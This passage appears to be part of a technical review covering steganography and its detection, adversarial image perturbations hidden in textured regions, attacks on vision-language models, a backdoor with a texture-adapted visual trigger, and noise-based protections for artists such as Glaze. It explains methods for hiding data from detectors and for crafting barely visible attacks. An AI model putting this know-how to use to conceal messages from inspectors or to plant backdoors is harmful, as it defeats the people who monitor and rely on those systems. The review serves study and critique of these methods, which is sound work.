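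SRNet scored only 0.501 on one of these methods, DeepMIH, while SiaStegNet scored 0.999 and the much older Xu-Net 0.969. SRNet's training had probably failed, since a simpler network found plenty of evidence in the same pictures. This is a reason for caution about the results in *Style as Cover* (2026), whose method hides a picture in a stylised image. On its images, SRNet was right 51.5% of the time and SiaStegNet 51.0%, compared with more than 60% on most competing methods. Accuracy stayed near 50% as the number of training examples grew, so a shortage of examples is a less likely explanation. But a different detector might still succeed where these two failed.

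### When the preference for texture becomes evidence

If a sender always hides changes in texture, a detector can concentrate on texture. Suppose all the changes lie in a quarter of the pixels, and every pixel gives equally noisy evidence. A detector that examines only that quarter collects as much evidence as one that adds up the whole picture, but with half the noise. Its d-prime is therefore twice as high. The gain is smaller in a real picture because the textured quarter is the noisiest.

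Holub and colleagues found this weakness in their own method. Their first version of S-UNIWARD used a σ of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, just enough to prevent division by zero. Wherever a filter output was close to zero, the distortion assigned to a change became enormous, so the texture contained narrow bands where changes were likely and others where they were unlikely. Changes of one grey level hardly move these bands, so an inspector can calculate roughly where they are from the altered image.

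One detector sorts pairs of neighbouring pixels by whether a hidden message is likely to change both pixels, only one, or neither. For each of these three groups, it counts how often each brightness difference from −10 to +10 occurs, which gives 63 numbers in all. A message makes large differences more common in the groups where changes are likely, while the group where neither pixel is likely to change provides a reference from the same picture.

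| Detector, at 0.4 bits per pixel | Error with the original σ | Error with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 63 counts sorted by chance of change | 2.0% | 45.2% |
| SRM, 34,671 statistics | 20.0% | 19.8% |

The general detector performed almost the same on both versions, because its statistics combine pixels from both kinds of band. A designer who tested only against SRM would have considered the first version secure. Raising σ to 1 smoothed out the bands and made the special detector almost useless.

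More general detectors use the same idea without relying on such a mistake. Denemark, Sedighi and colleagues (2014), in *Selection-channel-aware rich model for Steganalysis of digital images*, adapted SRM to use the estimated chance that each pixel had been changed. Even imprecise estimates substantially improved detection of three adaptive methods. Methods that confined their changes to the smallest areas appeared more vulnerable than those that spread them more evenly.

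Each of SRM's statistics depends on several neighbouring pixels, any of which may have changed. Denemark, Fridrich and Comesaña-Alfaro (2016), in *Improving Selection-Channel-Aware Steganalysis Features*, therefore used the combined expected effect of these changes, which improved detection of four adaptive methods. Neural detectors can use the estimates too. Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *Steganalysis based on awareness of selection-channel and deep learning*, designed a network that gives more weight to evidence from complex texture than from smooth areas. *Deep residual network for steganalysis of digital images* (2019), which introduced SRNet, reports a further gain from giving the network a map of likely changes as a second input.

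In colour pictures, adaptive methods tend to change the same pixels in the red, green and blue channels, because all three are textured in the same places. Goljan, Fridrich and Cogranne (2014), in *Rich model for Steganalysis of color images*, found that comparing the channels improves detection of adaptive methods much more than of non-adaptive ones.

### Choosing costs as a game

A sender can respond by making some changes outside the best texture. Suppose she must make one change, either in texture or in a smooth area, and an inspector can examine only one of the two. If he examines the right area, he notices the change 40% of the time in texture and 80% of the time in the smooth area. If she always chooses texture, he will always look there and catch her 40% of the time.

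Now suppose she chooses texture at random two thirds of the time. An inspector who looks at the texture catches her 2/3 × 40%, or about 27%, of the time. If he looks at the smooth area, he catches her 1/3 × 80% of the time, which is also about 27%, so knowing her strategy no longer helps him choose where to look. If he also looks at the texture two thirds of the time, neither can do better by changing strategy alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium. The sender still favours texture, but less than she would if the inspector ignored her preference.

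A case study from SPIE, a society for optics and photonics, analysed such a game for a two-pixel image. The inspector knew the costs and the message length but not the probability the sender had chosen for changing each pixel. The sender's equilibrium strategy differed from the usual one, which assumes an inspector who knows everything. But a real photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixels, and the best detector for it is unknown.

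In practice, senders often optimise against a particular detector instead, as Wang and colleagues did with SRNet. *Image Steganography based on Iteratively Adversarial Samples of A Synchronized-directions Sub-image* treats embedding as an adversarial attack, with changes that mislead a given detector, and tests the resulting images on both that detector and a retrained one. The test on the retrained detector is more important because an inspector who suspects the method can also retrain. Holub and colleagues warn that optimising against one set of statistics can make a message easier to detect with others.

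### Pictures from another source

In nearly all these tests, the detector learned from pictures in the same collection as the test pictures, with messages hidden by the same method and at the same rate. Holub and colleagues call this setup artificial and unlike real applications, but consider it suitable for comparing methods. Someone inspecting pictures from the internet usually doesn't know which camera took them or how their owners processed them.

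A detector can make more errors on pictures from a different camera because sensor noise also makes neighbouring pixels harder to predict. Suppose a detector has a d-prime of 2 on familiar pictures, with its criterion halfway between the two averages. It then raises false alarms on 16% of unaltered pictures and misses 16% of altered ones, about the same average error as SRNet's on HILL in BOSSbase. If pictures from a noisier camera raise all its scores by one standard deviation, false alarms increase to 50% and misses fall to 2%. If pictures from a camera with unusually little noise lower all its scores by the same amount, false alarms fall to 2% and misses increase to 50%. The d-prime is 2 in both cases, so the inspector could correct the criterion if he had enough unaltered pictures from the new camera.

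Some pictures are harder to inspect even for a detector that has trained on similar ones. At 0.4 bits per pixel, SRNet's error on HILL was more than nine percentage points higher on BOWS2 than on BOSSbase, although both tests used 10,000 greyscale pictures of the same size. In *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025) converted the raw ALASKA2 photographs with a standard program instead of the collection's own randomised processing, because that processing can make pictures so noisy that a detector's output does not respond to a message at all, in which case adjusting the criterion would not help.

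### The square-root law

A larger image can hold a longer message, but the safe length grows more slowly than the number of pixels. If the sender makes M changes among n similar pixels, the evidence grows with M while its random variation grows with √n, by the same reasoning as for a known faint pattern. D-prime is therefore proportional to M / √n, so M can grow only with √n if d-prime is to stay constant. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested this with three hiding methods and four detectors, and found close agreement.

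*Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the example of an image with four times as many pixels, which can hold only twice as many message bits at the same risk, so the rate per pixel must halve. Some versions of the law allow slightly more. According to *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (2016), about √n changes can carry about √n × log n message bits if no noise disturbs the image on its way. The choice of which pixels to change carries the extra bits. If 0.1 bits per pixel is safe in the smallest image below, the two versions allow the following rates in larger ones.

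| Image size | Safe rate by the simple law | Safe rate with the log factor |
|---|---|---|
| 256 by 256 | 0.100 bits per pixel | 0.100 |
| 512 by 512 | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| 1,024 by 1,024 | 0.025 | 0.031 |

SRM's results fit this pattern. At 0.4 bits per pixel, its error on S-UNIWARD was 24.7% for 256 by 256 pixel pictures and 19.8% for the full 512 by 512 versions. However, shrinking a photograph also makes neighbouring pixels less alike, so size alone may not explain the gap.

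The law describes how the safe length grows but doesn't give its value for a particular picture. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) says the law is not usable as it stands, because a uniform cover is much less secure than a textured one of the same size. *Payload Scaling for Adaptive Steganography* likewise found that a version for adaptive methods was not tight enough at realistic image sizes.

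The law also depends on assumptions about the sender. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) points to theoretical schemes in which the safe length grows in direct proportion to the size of the cover, and attributes the difference to disagreement about which schemes are realistic. A sender who could perfectly imitate the statistics of unaltered pictures would leave no evidence to accumulate. Holub and colleagues consider perfect security unattainable for digital photographs because nobody has an exact model of them.

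Dworetzky and Fridrich studied a sender who divides a message among many pictures and an inspector who combines a detector's scores for all of them. They hid the data with HILL and fixed the inspector's error at 20%. When the sender and the inspector had the same detector, in sets of up to 4,096 pictures, the size of the safe message grew as the number of pictures raised to a power between just under 0.8 and 0.85. With an exponent of 0.85, 16 times as many pictures can safely hold about 10.6 times as much data, compared with 4 times under the square-root law.

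The faster growth comes from pictures in which a message hardly affects the detector's score. With more pictures to choose from, the sender has more of these and can give them a larger share of the data. Suppose she fills the least responsive pictures completely and leaves the rest empty. For small values of x, let the share of pictures in which a full message shifts the score by less than √x be proportional to x^β. The safe length is then proportional to

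n^(1 / (1 + β)),

where n is the number of pictures. A β of 1 gives the square-root law. For one of the networks that Dworetzky and Fridrich tested, β was 0.33, which predicts an exponent of 0.75, and the measured value was 0.74.

This advantage depends on guessing which detector the inspector will use. A sender who used SRM to choose her pictures, and filled them in this way, achieved an exponent of only 0.40 against SRNet and 0.13 against another network. At 0.13, 16 times as many pictures could hold only 1.4 times as much data. Pictures that SRM rated as safe were not safe from the newer detector. A more cautious strategy, which gives each picture enough data to shift SRM's score by the same amount, achieved 0.50 against SRNet and 0.66 against the other network.

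When the inspector's detector differed from the sender's, the exponent fell for the sender who filled the least responsive pictures, even if the inspector's detector was the weaker one. Dworetzky and Fridrich therefore advise a sender to decide in advance how many pictures she will post from an account, and to set the amount of data in each one accordingly. If she uses a rate that would be safe for one picture alone, an inspector who checks the whole account will eventually have enough evidence to detect the hidden data.

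## Adversarial changes placed in textured regions

A steganographer succeeds if nobody notices the message, but someone attacking an image classifier must also make the classifier give a wrong answer. If the attacker knows the classifier's weights and any wrong label will do, the change needed is often too small to see anywhere in the picture. The change must be larger if the attacker doesn't know the weights, if the developers have trained the classifier to resist attacks, or if the attacker wants it to be almost certain of a particular wrong label. Larger changes can show as a faint pattern in smooth areas, and by 2018 researchers were placing them in textured areas instead.

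### What it costs to leave smooth areas alone

The usual L-infinity limit lets an attack change every pixel by up to the same amount. Like the strength of a uniform watermark, this limit must be low enough to hide changes in the smoothest part of the picture. A strength map instead scales the change at each pixel by a number from 0 to 1, much as a perceptual mask does for a watermark.

Whether placing changes in texture helps an attacker depends on whether they affect the classifier as much as changes elsewhere. They do for a linear classifier whose weights are all the same size, because only the sum of the changes matters. For example, an attack that alters every pixel by four grey levels would affect this classifier as much as one that confines the same total change to a texture with a standard deviation of 30.

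| Share of the picture that changes | Change per pixel | L2 norm relative to the uniform attack | PSNR | Standard deviation of the texture afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 4 | 1 | 36.1 dB | 30.3 |
| Half | 8 | 1.4 | 33.1 dB | 31.0 |
| A tenth | 40 | 3.2 | 26.1 dB | 50 |

All three attacks shift the score equally. The second is worse than the first by the norms and PSNR, but it leaves half of the picture untouched and barely alters the texture in the other half. The third is stronger than the texture meant to hide it. A picture with only a little texture therefore cannot hide a change of this size well.

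Deep networks need not follow this rule. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) illustrated this in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* with three strength maps made of random blotches unrelated to the picture's content. Each attack altered the picture in small steps until the network classified it as a slug with more than 99% confidence.

| Average strength of the map | Steps needed | Steps a linear classifier would need | Largest possible average change per pixel |
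|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 14 | 14 | 6.0 steps |
| 0.14 | 17 | 43 | 2.4 steps |
| 0.04 | 86 | 151 | 3.4 steps |

The figures in the third column are calculated from the first attack, on the assumption that the number of steps grows as the map shrinks. The attacks succeeded in fewer steps than that, and the total change did not grow. Göpfert and colleagues attribute this to how a convolutional network combines features from the whole picture, which makes a feature's strength matter more than its exact location. They also warn that a narrower map forces larger changes on the remaining pixels, making the traces there more obvious. One example cannot establish how the required effort grows in general, but it shows that an attack can succeed while leaving most of a picture almost unchanged.

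### Local entropy as the map

To hide the attack, Göpfert and colleagues replaced the random blotches with a map of local entropy. They converted the picture to greyscale and computed the entropy of the grey levels in a small window around each pixel. Areas with many different grey levels received most of the change.

Göpfert and colleagues based their reasoning on eye movements rather than masking experiments. People inspect a scene by moving their eyes from one point of interest to the next, and the researchers assumed that an attack stays hidden as long as it does not make a dull area interesting. Computing interest directly would require understanding the scene, so they used entropy instead. Their user study recorded only which button people pressed, so it can show that the changes are hard to see but not why, although they say it confirms their hypothesis about eye movements.

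Local entropy has the same weakness as pixel entropy: it does not depend on how the pixels are arranged. An area of sky that brightens evenly through 32 grey levels has an entropy of 5 bits, although it is smooth and should hide very little. A clean edge between two flat areas has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so entropy is a better guide there than local variance, which is high at such an edge. But edges in photographs are blurred and noisy, so a window that crosses one contains many grey levels, and the flat pixels beside the edge may get a high value too. This probably explains why Göpfert and colleagues found faint traces of their attack around pronounced edges.

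### Thirty-five people and 240 pairs

The user study compared the entropy-guided attack with the uniform one it was based on. Göpfert and colleagues took 80 photographs from ImageNet, four from each of 20 categories, and altered two copies of each photograph, one with each attack. They ran both attacks until Inception v3, a standard image classifier of the time, assigned the same wrong label with 99% confidence.

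Each of the 35 participants saw every original paired with itself, with the uniform version and with the entropy-guided version, for a total of 240 pairs per person and 8,400 judgments. The order of the pairs and the side on which each picture appeared were random. Each pair stayed on the screen for five seconds, and the participant then clicked "Identical" or "Different", with no time limit.

Participants almost always called identical pictures identical. They called the uniform pairs identical less than half the time and the entropy-guided pairs more than half the time, and both rates differed from one half by a statistically significant amount. The difference between the two attacks was very large (Cohen's d of about 2.29). If d was calculated using the standard deviation of participants' individual differences between the attacks, about 99% of people would find the entropy-guided changes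 harder to see.

Cohen's d, which is different from d-prime, is the average difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation among participants. It measures how consistent an effect is, not how large it is in percentage points. A d of about 2.3 could come from a gap of 10 points with a standard deviation of 4.4, or from a gap of 40 points with a standard deviation of 17.5. Göpfert and colleagues show the percentages only in a plot.

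### Harder to see, but not invisible

The last of Göpfert and colleagues' five tests compared the entropy-guided pairs with truly identical ones, and participants called the altered pairs identical significantly less often. They must have seen a difference on some trials, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the entropy-guided pictures are "not perceived as differing from their respective originals". The paper's discussion describes the changes as barely perceptible, which fits the data better.

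A person who saw no change would answer "Identical" nearly every time, as he does for identical pairs, so the test against one half adds little. The share of "Identical" answers also depends on how much evidence people want before they click "Different". Suppose the alteration has a d-prime of 1.4 in a simple model where participants compare the evidence of a difference with a fixed criterion.

| Identical pairs called identical | Altered pairs called identical |
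|---|---|
| 99% | 82% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 85% | 36% |

The three groups see the alteration equally well, but the first two call most altered pairs identical and the third does not. A forced-choice test would have avoided this problem.

An average over 80 pictures also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If people call 60% of the altered pairs identical, each change may go unnoticed 60% of the time, or everyone may miss the change in 60% of the pictures and spot it at once in the rest. An attacker who can choose the picture would much prefer the second case.

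It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from texture. The uniform attack altered the whole picture, whereas the entropy-guided one used an on-off map that left some areas unchanged. Smaller altered areas might be harder to find wherever they lie. A third attack, with a random map covering the same share of the picture, would have separated the two effects. The comparison was still sensible for practical purposes, because it held the effect on the network constant and let the norms differ. The viewers had the original in front of them, so people who see only the altered picture would probably notice less.

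### Maps based on variance and just noticeable differences

Other researchers in the same period used maps closer to the models of human vision used in image compression. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020) added a just-noticeable-difference (JND) map for pixels to two simple attacks in *AdvJND*. In *GreedyFool*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) measured visibility from local standard deviation, brightness and colour, and searched for a few pixels to change. Wang and colleagues used one JND map for pixels and another for block frequencies in *Perception Improvement for Free*.

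| Method | What guided the change | Viewers | What the comparison held equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-guided attack | Local entropy | 35, who judged pairs as identical or different | The network's certainty |
| AdvJND | JND for each pixel | None | The largest permitted change |
| GreedyFool | Standard deviation in a window of 3 by 3 pixels, with brightness and colour | 60, who scored visibility from 0 to 10 | The set of pictures |
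| JND-guided black-box attack | JND for each pixel or frequency | 10, who scored quality from 1 to 5 | The average rate of success |

AdvJND provides the clearest figures for how much success an attacker gives up by placing changes in textured regions. The figures below show the share of pictures still labelled correctly after each attack, with a maximum change of a fifth of the brightness scale, or 51 grey levels.

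| | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | MiniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.3% | 83.4% | 97.8% |
| One step, uniform | 12.9% | 9.0% | 43.6% |
| One step, with the JND map | 29.5% | 9.2% | 58.5% |
| Many steps, uniform | 5.7% | 7.5% | 1.3% |
| Many steps, with the JND map | 16.6% | 7.5% | 2.4% |

On MiniImageNet, which consists of ordinary photographs, the map made the one-step attack much weaker but weakened the repeated one by only about a percentage point. Recalculating the change after each step seems to let an attack make up for most of what it loses in smooth areas. The map weakened attacks most on FashionMNIST, whose small pictures of clothes on plain backgrounds contain little texture.

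The comparison fixed only the largest permitted change, so the map also reduced the total change. Cleaner-looking pictures and fewer successful attacks were therefore to be expected. Zhang and colleagues argue that the distribution helps as well. In their examples, the guided attack with a limit of 51 levels looked about as clean as a uniform one with a limit of 2.6 and succeeded more often. But they relied on their own inspection and on histograms of edge directions, which do not measure what people notice. They also squared the map's values to make edges stand out even more from smooth areas. On a picture of trousers, most of the change ended up along the outline, which is a poor place to hide it according to the thresholds that Chandler and colleagues measured.

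GreedyFool, at the other extreme, often changes a single pixel. Liu and colleagues divide the perceived strength of each change by the local standard deviation, so a change counts for less in a busy area. They set no upper limit on visibility, so the attack never fails because a change would be too visible, but it may make a conspicuous one. It succeeded on all 1,000 test pictures.

The viewing test used 150 altered pictures from each of three attacks, all made from the same 15 originals. Participants had five seconds to score the difference between an altered picture and its original. GreedyFool had the lowest average score in each of the ten categories. The other two attacks were one that changes a single pixel without regard to visibility and an earlier one based on local variance. The pictures came from CIFAR-10 and were 32 by 32 pixels, so one altered pixel was a much larger part of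 the picture than it would be in a full-size photograph. No scores are reported for pairs of identical pictures, so it is unclear what score participants would have given when nothing had changed.

Liu and colleagues regard their measure as a better guide to visibility than the norms. Among their ten sample pictures, a single pixel that changed by 210 levels received a visibility value of 0.34, while changes of at most 72 levels to another picture received 1.01. These examples show that the measure and the norms disagree, but not which is right. A low value is not independent evidence that a change is hard to see, because the attack was designed to keep the measure low. The scores from the 60 participants are better evidence, and they do not always match the measure. For dogs, the earlier variance-based attack has a lower published visibility value than GreedyFool (0.53 against 1.01), but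 the participants preferred GreedyFool. The values may belong to single examples and the scores to averages, which would explain the difference.

The 3 by 3 pixel window is another likely weakness, because a window that small gives a high value on a sharp edge even if smooth areas begin two pixels away. Winkler and Süsstrunk got their best predictions from the smoothest nearby square of about 9 by 9 pixels.

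### The same success with a better-looking picture

The test by Wang and colleagues is the most informative about how visibly the attacks distort a picture, because they adjusted the attacks until their average success rates were about the same. They computed the changes on Inception v3 and tried them on six other networks, using 1,000 photographs. This is a black-box attack, in which the attacker cannot see inside the target network and relies on a substitute. Ten volunteers then compared 50 altered pictures from each attack with the originals, for two seconds each. A score of 1 meant a very disturbing picture, 3 an acceptable distortion, 4 a slight one and 5 an almost imperceptible one.

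| Underlying attack | Uniform limit | JND map for pixels | JND map for frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 27.8% success, score 1.79 | 27.8%, 2.88 | 29.8%, 3.79 |
| MIM (several steps with momentum) | 38.6%, 2.12 | 38.8%, 3.17 | 39.5%, 3.80 |
| DIM (also varies the input at random) | 49.5%, 2.15 | 50.3%, 3.15 | 50.5%, 3.58 |

The maps improved every score by at least one point without lowering average success. Wang and colleagues also compared success rates after weakening the uniform attacks until a computed measure of quality was about the same. In that comparison, the pixel map raised the success rate by 2 to 4.5 percentage points and the frequency map raised it by 10 to 13.

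This supports the paper's claim that the improvement does not lower the attack's success rate, but only as an average over the six target networks. Three of them were hardened by training on adversarial pictures as well as ordinary ones. With DIM, the uniform attack succeeded 67% of the time on the three ordinary networks and 32% on the hardened ones. The frequency map changed these figures to 55% and 46%, weakening the attack on ordinary networks and strengthening it on hardened ones. The pixel map left both nearly unchanged, at 67% and 34%.

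No score reached 4, so the changes were still visible on average. Changes in the pixel version were almost bound to be visible, because it needed up to 2.35 times the map's limits to match the uniform attack. In a flat mid-grey area, where the map allows about three levels, the attack could use about seven, which was half the uniform limit of 14 but well above the estimated threshold.

Texture is also only part of the reason for the frequency map's advantage. The map combines masking by local contrast with the eye's sensitivity to each frequency, so it moves the change both to busy places and to frequencies that people see poorly. The volunteers' scores do not separate the two effects.

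These methods attacked networks that were replaced long ago, so their exact success rates are now mainly of historical interest. The results from human viewers are more likely to still hold, because human vision has not changed.

### Pictures that are nothing but texture

Deng and Karam (2020), in *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition*, provide evidence that texture does not hide changes from classifiers as it does from people. If it did, pictures of bark, fabric and gravel should be hard to attack. They trained four kinds of network on each of six collections of textures and materials, for 24 classifiers in total. They then computed universal perturbations, each a single fixed pattern that an attacker adds to every picture.

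A universal pattern is not fitted to the picture it is added to, so the attacker can predict the texture of a new picture no better than the classifier can. Even so, four of the methods compared generally changed the label of more than 70% of the test pictures in every collection. The patterns were derived from the classifiers' own weights, and the uniform ones could change pixels by up to ten grey levels, which is fairly large. But the surrounding texture did not protect these classifiers, and it would not protect a linear classifier either.

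Deng and Karam also found that a pixel norm may be a poor guide to visibility in such pictures. Their method therefore sets a separate limit for each block frequency, based on the just-noticeable difference (JND) on a plain background. These limits are the same for every picture, so the method relies on the pattern's frequency rather than its location to hide it. They let the pattern exceed the JND at high frequencies because this made the attack stronger with little apparent loss of quality.

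### Vision-language models

Texture plays varying roles in several more recent attacks on models that take both pictures and text. *VIP* (2025), which alters pictures to hide part of their content from such models, found that a fixed limit of 51 grey levels gave lower image quality than no fixed limit. The paper attributes this to texture, since the fixed limit allowed conspicuous changes in flat areas. The quality scores come from formulas, so they support this explanation only indirectly.

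In *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, Fang, Fang and Wang (2026) combine a change to the text with a "texture-constrained" image perturbation. The term refers to the scale of the pattern in the perturbation, which they build from a wavelet decomposition, not to textured regions of the image. They expect the pattern to be imperceptible because of this constraint and an L-infinity limit, but neither guarantees it, since visibility also depends on the area the pattern covers.

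*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) tries to limit visibility by changing at most four small patches. The paper argues that faint noise across a whole picture can disturb viewers more than a few local changes, because visibility depends on extent as well as strength. This is plausible, and pooling in models such as DCTune also makes predicted visibility increase with extent. With an exponent of 4, however, strength counts for much more than area. Doubling the change in one patch has the same effect on the pooled value as repeating the original change in 16 equally sensitive patches. A strong patch in a smooth area may therefore be easier to notice than weak noise everywhere. The paper tested the attack on four open models from 2023, including LLaVA-1.5, so its success rates may not apply to 2026 models.

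Adapting a pattern to the texture is also useful during training. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show this in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* with a backdoor, a concealed response that an attacker trains into a model. The backdoor's visual trigger is fainter on smooth pictures and stronger on complex ones.

### Visible to people and effective on other models

A perturbation transfers if it also misleads models that the attacker did not use to compute it. *SCOOTER* (2025) examined unrestricted attacks, which have no norm limit and may, for example, alter colours. For each attack, it compared how natural people found a picture with how many models the picture misled. Most of the attacks showed no consistent relation between the two, and the paper describes fooling people and fooling several models as largely separate goals. Whether people can see a change is therefore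 weak evidence of whether it will mislead other models.

Similarity between models is a more useful guide than texture to whether an attack will work on another network. *IAP* (2025) places a patch where a computed measure predicts people are least likely to notice it. When the researchers tried the altered pictures on six other networks, success depended on how closely the target's architecture resembled the original network's and on the two networks' relative size. Neither factor involves the texture around the patch. The paper measures visibility with formulas such as SSIM, which gave a score of 0.95 near a circular patch, but SSIM poorly predicts what people see in busy areas.

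In *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight participants looked at one picture at a time, without the original for comparison, and said whether it was original or modified. The test used 50 unaltered pictures and 50 from each of four attacks designed to transfer. The unaltered pictures make it possible to estimate d-prime from the answers.

| Pictures | Called original | Approximate d-prime |
|---|---|---|
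| Unaltered | 91.5% | |
| DiffAttack | 57.0% | 1.20 |
| GI-FGSM | 19.2% | 2.24 |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 19.0% | 2.25 |
| P2FA | 11.5% | 2.57 |

The 91.5% for unaltered pictures is a better reference than the 50% that the paper gives as chance, which would make DiffAttack seem undetectable. A d-prime of 1.2 corresponds to about 80% correct in a two-display test, so even the least visible attack was at about the usual detection threshold. The other three were far above it. The study had only eight participants, so the paper treats these results as a rough indication. They are still a reason to be wary of the word "imperceptible", because viewers recognised most of the altered pictures from three of the attacks without an original for comparison.

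### Noticing a change and being influenced by it

All of these viewing tests measure whether people notice an alteration, but a change may also influence what people think they see. Either effect can occur without the other. Someone who notices a strange ripple in a photograph of an umbrella will still call it an umbrella, while someone who notices nothing may lean slightly towards a wrong answer.

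Göpfert and colleagues cite *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed and colleagues, 2018), which found that certain adversarial pictures also worsen human decisions when people have only a short time to decide. The perturbations in these pictures transferred well between computer models. The time limit matters because people who can look for longer may correct a first impression.

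Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used a test that can detect a much weaker effect. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, although neither contained one. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two grey levels. This is below the three levels that the pixel formula allows on a flat mid-grey surface.

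A forced choice makes people pick one version even if they feel they are guessing, so a slight preference shows up in the average. The result does not mean that people mistake such a picture for a cat. If 52% of choices went in the predicted direction, it would take about 2,500 choices for the gap from 50% to reach twice its standard error. A bias this small would hardly affect one person's view of one picture, though it might add up if very many people made close decisions.

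A change below the detection threshold can still have an effect, because the evidence there is weaker but not zero. A JND map estimates the threshold for noticing a change but doesn't estimate how the change influences a person's judgment.

Texture may reduce a perturbation's influence on people's judgments as well as its visibility. Contrast masking and noise masking both weaken the visual system's evidence about the added pattern, whatever the person uses that evidence for. But the two studies of human judgments limited their perturbations by a norm and did not place them in texture. A test would have to give people the same kind of choice with perturbations in smooth and in textured areas, adjusted to be equally hard to notice.

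## Protections that depend on what people can see

Artists who post their work online want viewers to see it as they made it, but many also want to stop image generators from learning their style. Several programs try to meet both goals by adding noise that affects a model more than a viewer. Two ways of protecting classifiers from adversarial perturbations also depend on what people can see. Developers can train a classifier to withstand every change too small to see, and people can inspect pictures for larger changes.

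### Noise that disrupts imitation

To imitate an artist, a forger fine-tunes an image generator, which means training it further on some of her pictures. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, report that this can take as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. Their program, also called Glaze, alters pictures before the artist posts them. It first uses an existing model to redraw a picture x in a different style, such as Van Gogh's, which gives a target picture t. It then searches for a small change δ that minimises

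‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(t)‖² + α × max(LPIPS(x + δ, x) − p, 0).

Φ is the generator's encoder. The first term is the squared distance between the features of the altered picture and those of the target. The second, weighted by α, penalizes changes whose LPIPS value exceeds the limit p. The original and the target show the same subject, so the search mostly alters features related to style. A generator fine-tuned on the altered pictures should then associate the artist's name with a mixture of her style and the target's.

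Nightshade and PhotoGuard are related programs with different aims. Nightshade makes a model associate an artist's style with unrelated concepts, according to the website of LightShed, a project that tests such protections. PhotoGuard protects photographs from unwanted editing. Shan and colleagues explain that it is designed to shrink all the features an encoder extracts, so that an editing model has little information to use. They argue that this spreads the permitted change over features unrelated to style, so it does not prevent imitation.

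Shan and colleagues chose a limit of p = 0.05 by asking artists what they would accept. They showed 1,156 artists three pairs each of original and altered pictures and asked whether they would post the altered versions on their personal websites. More than 92% were willing at 0.05, but only about a third were at 0.2. Raising the limit to 0.2 would have gained little, because the share of artists who rated the protection successful was 93.3% at 0.05 and 96.1% at 0.2.

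These answers measure tolerance, not visibility. Shan and colleagues describe the noise at 0.2 as clearly visible, and over 80% of the artists said they had already used more disruptive methods, such as visible watermarks or low resolution. An artist may see the noise at 0.05 and accept it for the sake of the protection. The formula also does nothing to keep the noise fainter than the limit, since the penalty is zero for every change below p.

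Another program, Mist, makes large changes. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reports an average PSNR of 25.9 dB for 19 Van Gogh paintings with Mist's noise. That corresponds to a typical change of about 13 grey levels, whereas the pixel formula for just noticeable differences allows about three on a flat mid-grey surface. The noise would be visible on a plain background, though thick brushwork might hide it.

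### Why flat colour is harder to protect

The Glaze Project warns on its website that the noise its program adds is more visible on art with flat colours and smooth backgrounds. Such areas mask noise less than textured ones do. If a change of ten grey levels is necessary to move an encoder's features far enough, that change is just within the limit of 10.8 computed earlier for a textured area, but more than three times the limit for flat mid-grey. An artist who draws cartoons must then accept either visible noise or weaker protection.

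The LPIPS limit does not solve this problem. Hammou and colleagues found that LPIPS followed human thresholds well when noise surrounded the target, but on a plain background it followed them less closely than PSNR did. Noise with the same LPIPS value of 0.05 may therefore be hidden in an oil painting and obvious in a cartoon. LPIPS also averages differences over the whole picture, so a conspicuous patch in one flat corner can stay within the limit. A local difference of 0.5 in a tenth of the picture, and none elsewhere, gives the same average as a difference of 0.05 everywhere.

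Version 2.0 of Glaze was meant to protect smooth art better. VentureBeat reported that the download page mentioned anime and cartoons, and that Ben Zhao, who leads the project, promised more disruptive flaws in any imitation. But Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, found that version 2.0 added more visible noise than the earlier version to the work of an artist who draws in a cartoon style. They tested the new version on only this artist's work, so the comparison is weak evidence about paintings with more texture.

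### How much protection survives processing

A forger can process the pictures before training on them. Shan and colleagues tested this by adding random noise or applying JPEG compression, then trying to repair the lost quality with other programs. Artists still judged the protection successful in at least 85.3% of their ratings. However, they also counted it as successful when the imitation was merely of poor quality. Processing that damages the picture therefore makes Glaze look strong, even if it removes much of the protective noise. The result applies only to the processing that Shan and colleagues tried.

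Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze 1.1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, a program designed to prevent fake personal pictures. They chose five historical and five living artists, fine-tuned a generator on 18 protected pictures by each, and used it to make pictures of ten new subjects in that artist's style. Paid online workers compared each result with one from a generator trained on the same artist's unprotected work. Five people judged each pair for quality and five for style. If protection had no effect, the workers should have preferred the result from protected art half the time.

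| Protection | No processing | Best single method | Best of four methods for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze 1.1.1 | 26.5% | 40.5% | 53.9% |
| Mist | 14.2% | 43.5% | 57.7% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 16.7% | 44.5% | 54.5% |

The figures average the answers on quality and style. All three programs clearly disrupted imitation when the forger did nothing to counter them, but much less when he used ready-made image tools. The best single method, which replaces many of the picture's details with a generative model's guesses, did not completely remove the effect of Glaze. On quality alone, people preferred its results 39.4% of the time. Even if the five votes on each pair had always agreed, leaving only 100 independent answers, this would be about two standard errors below 50%.

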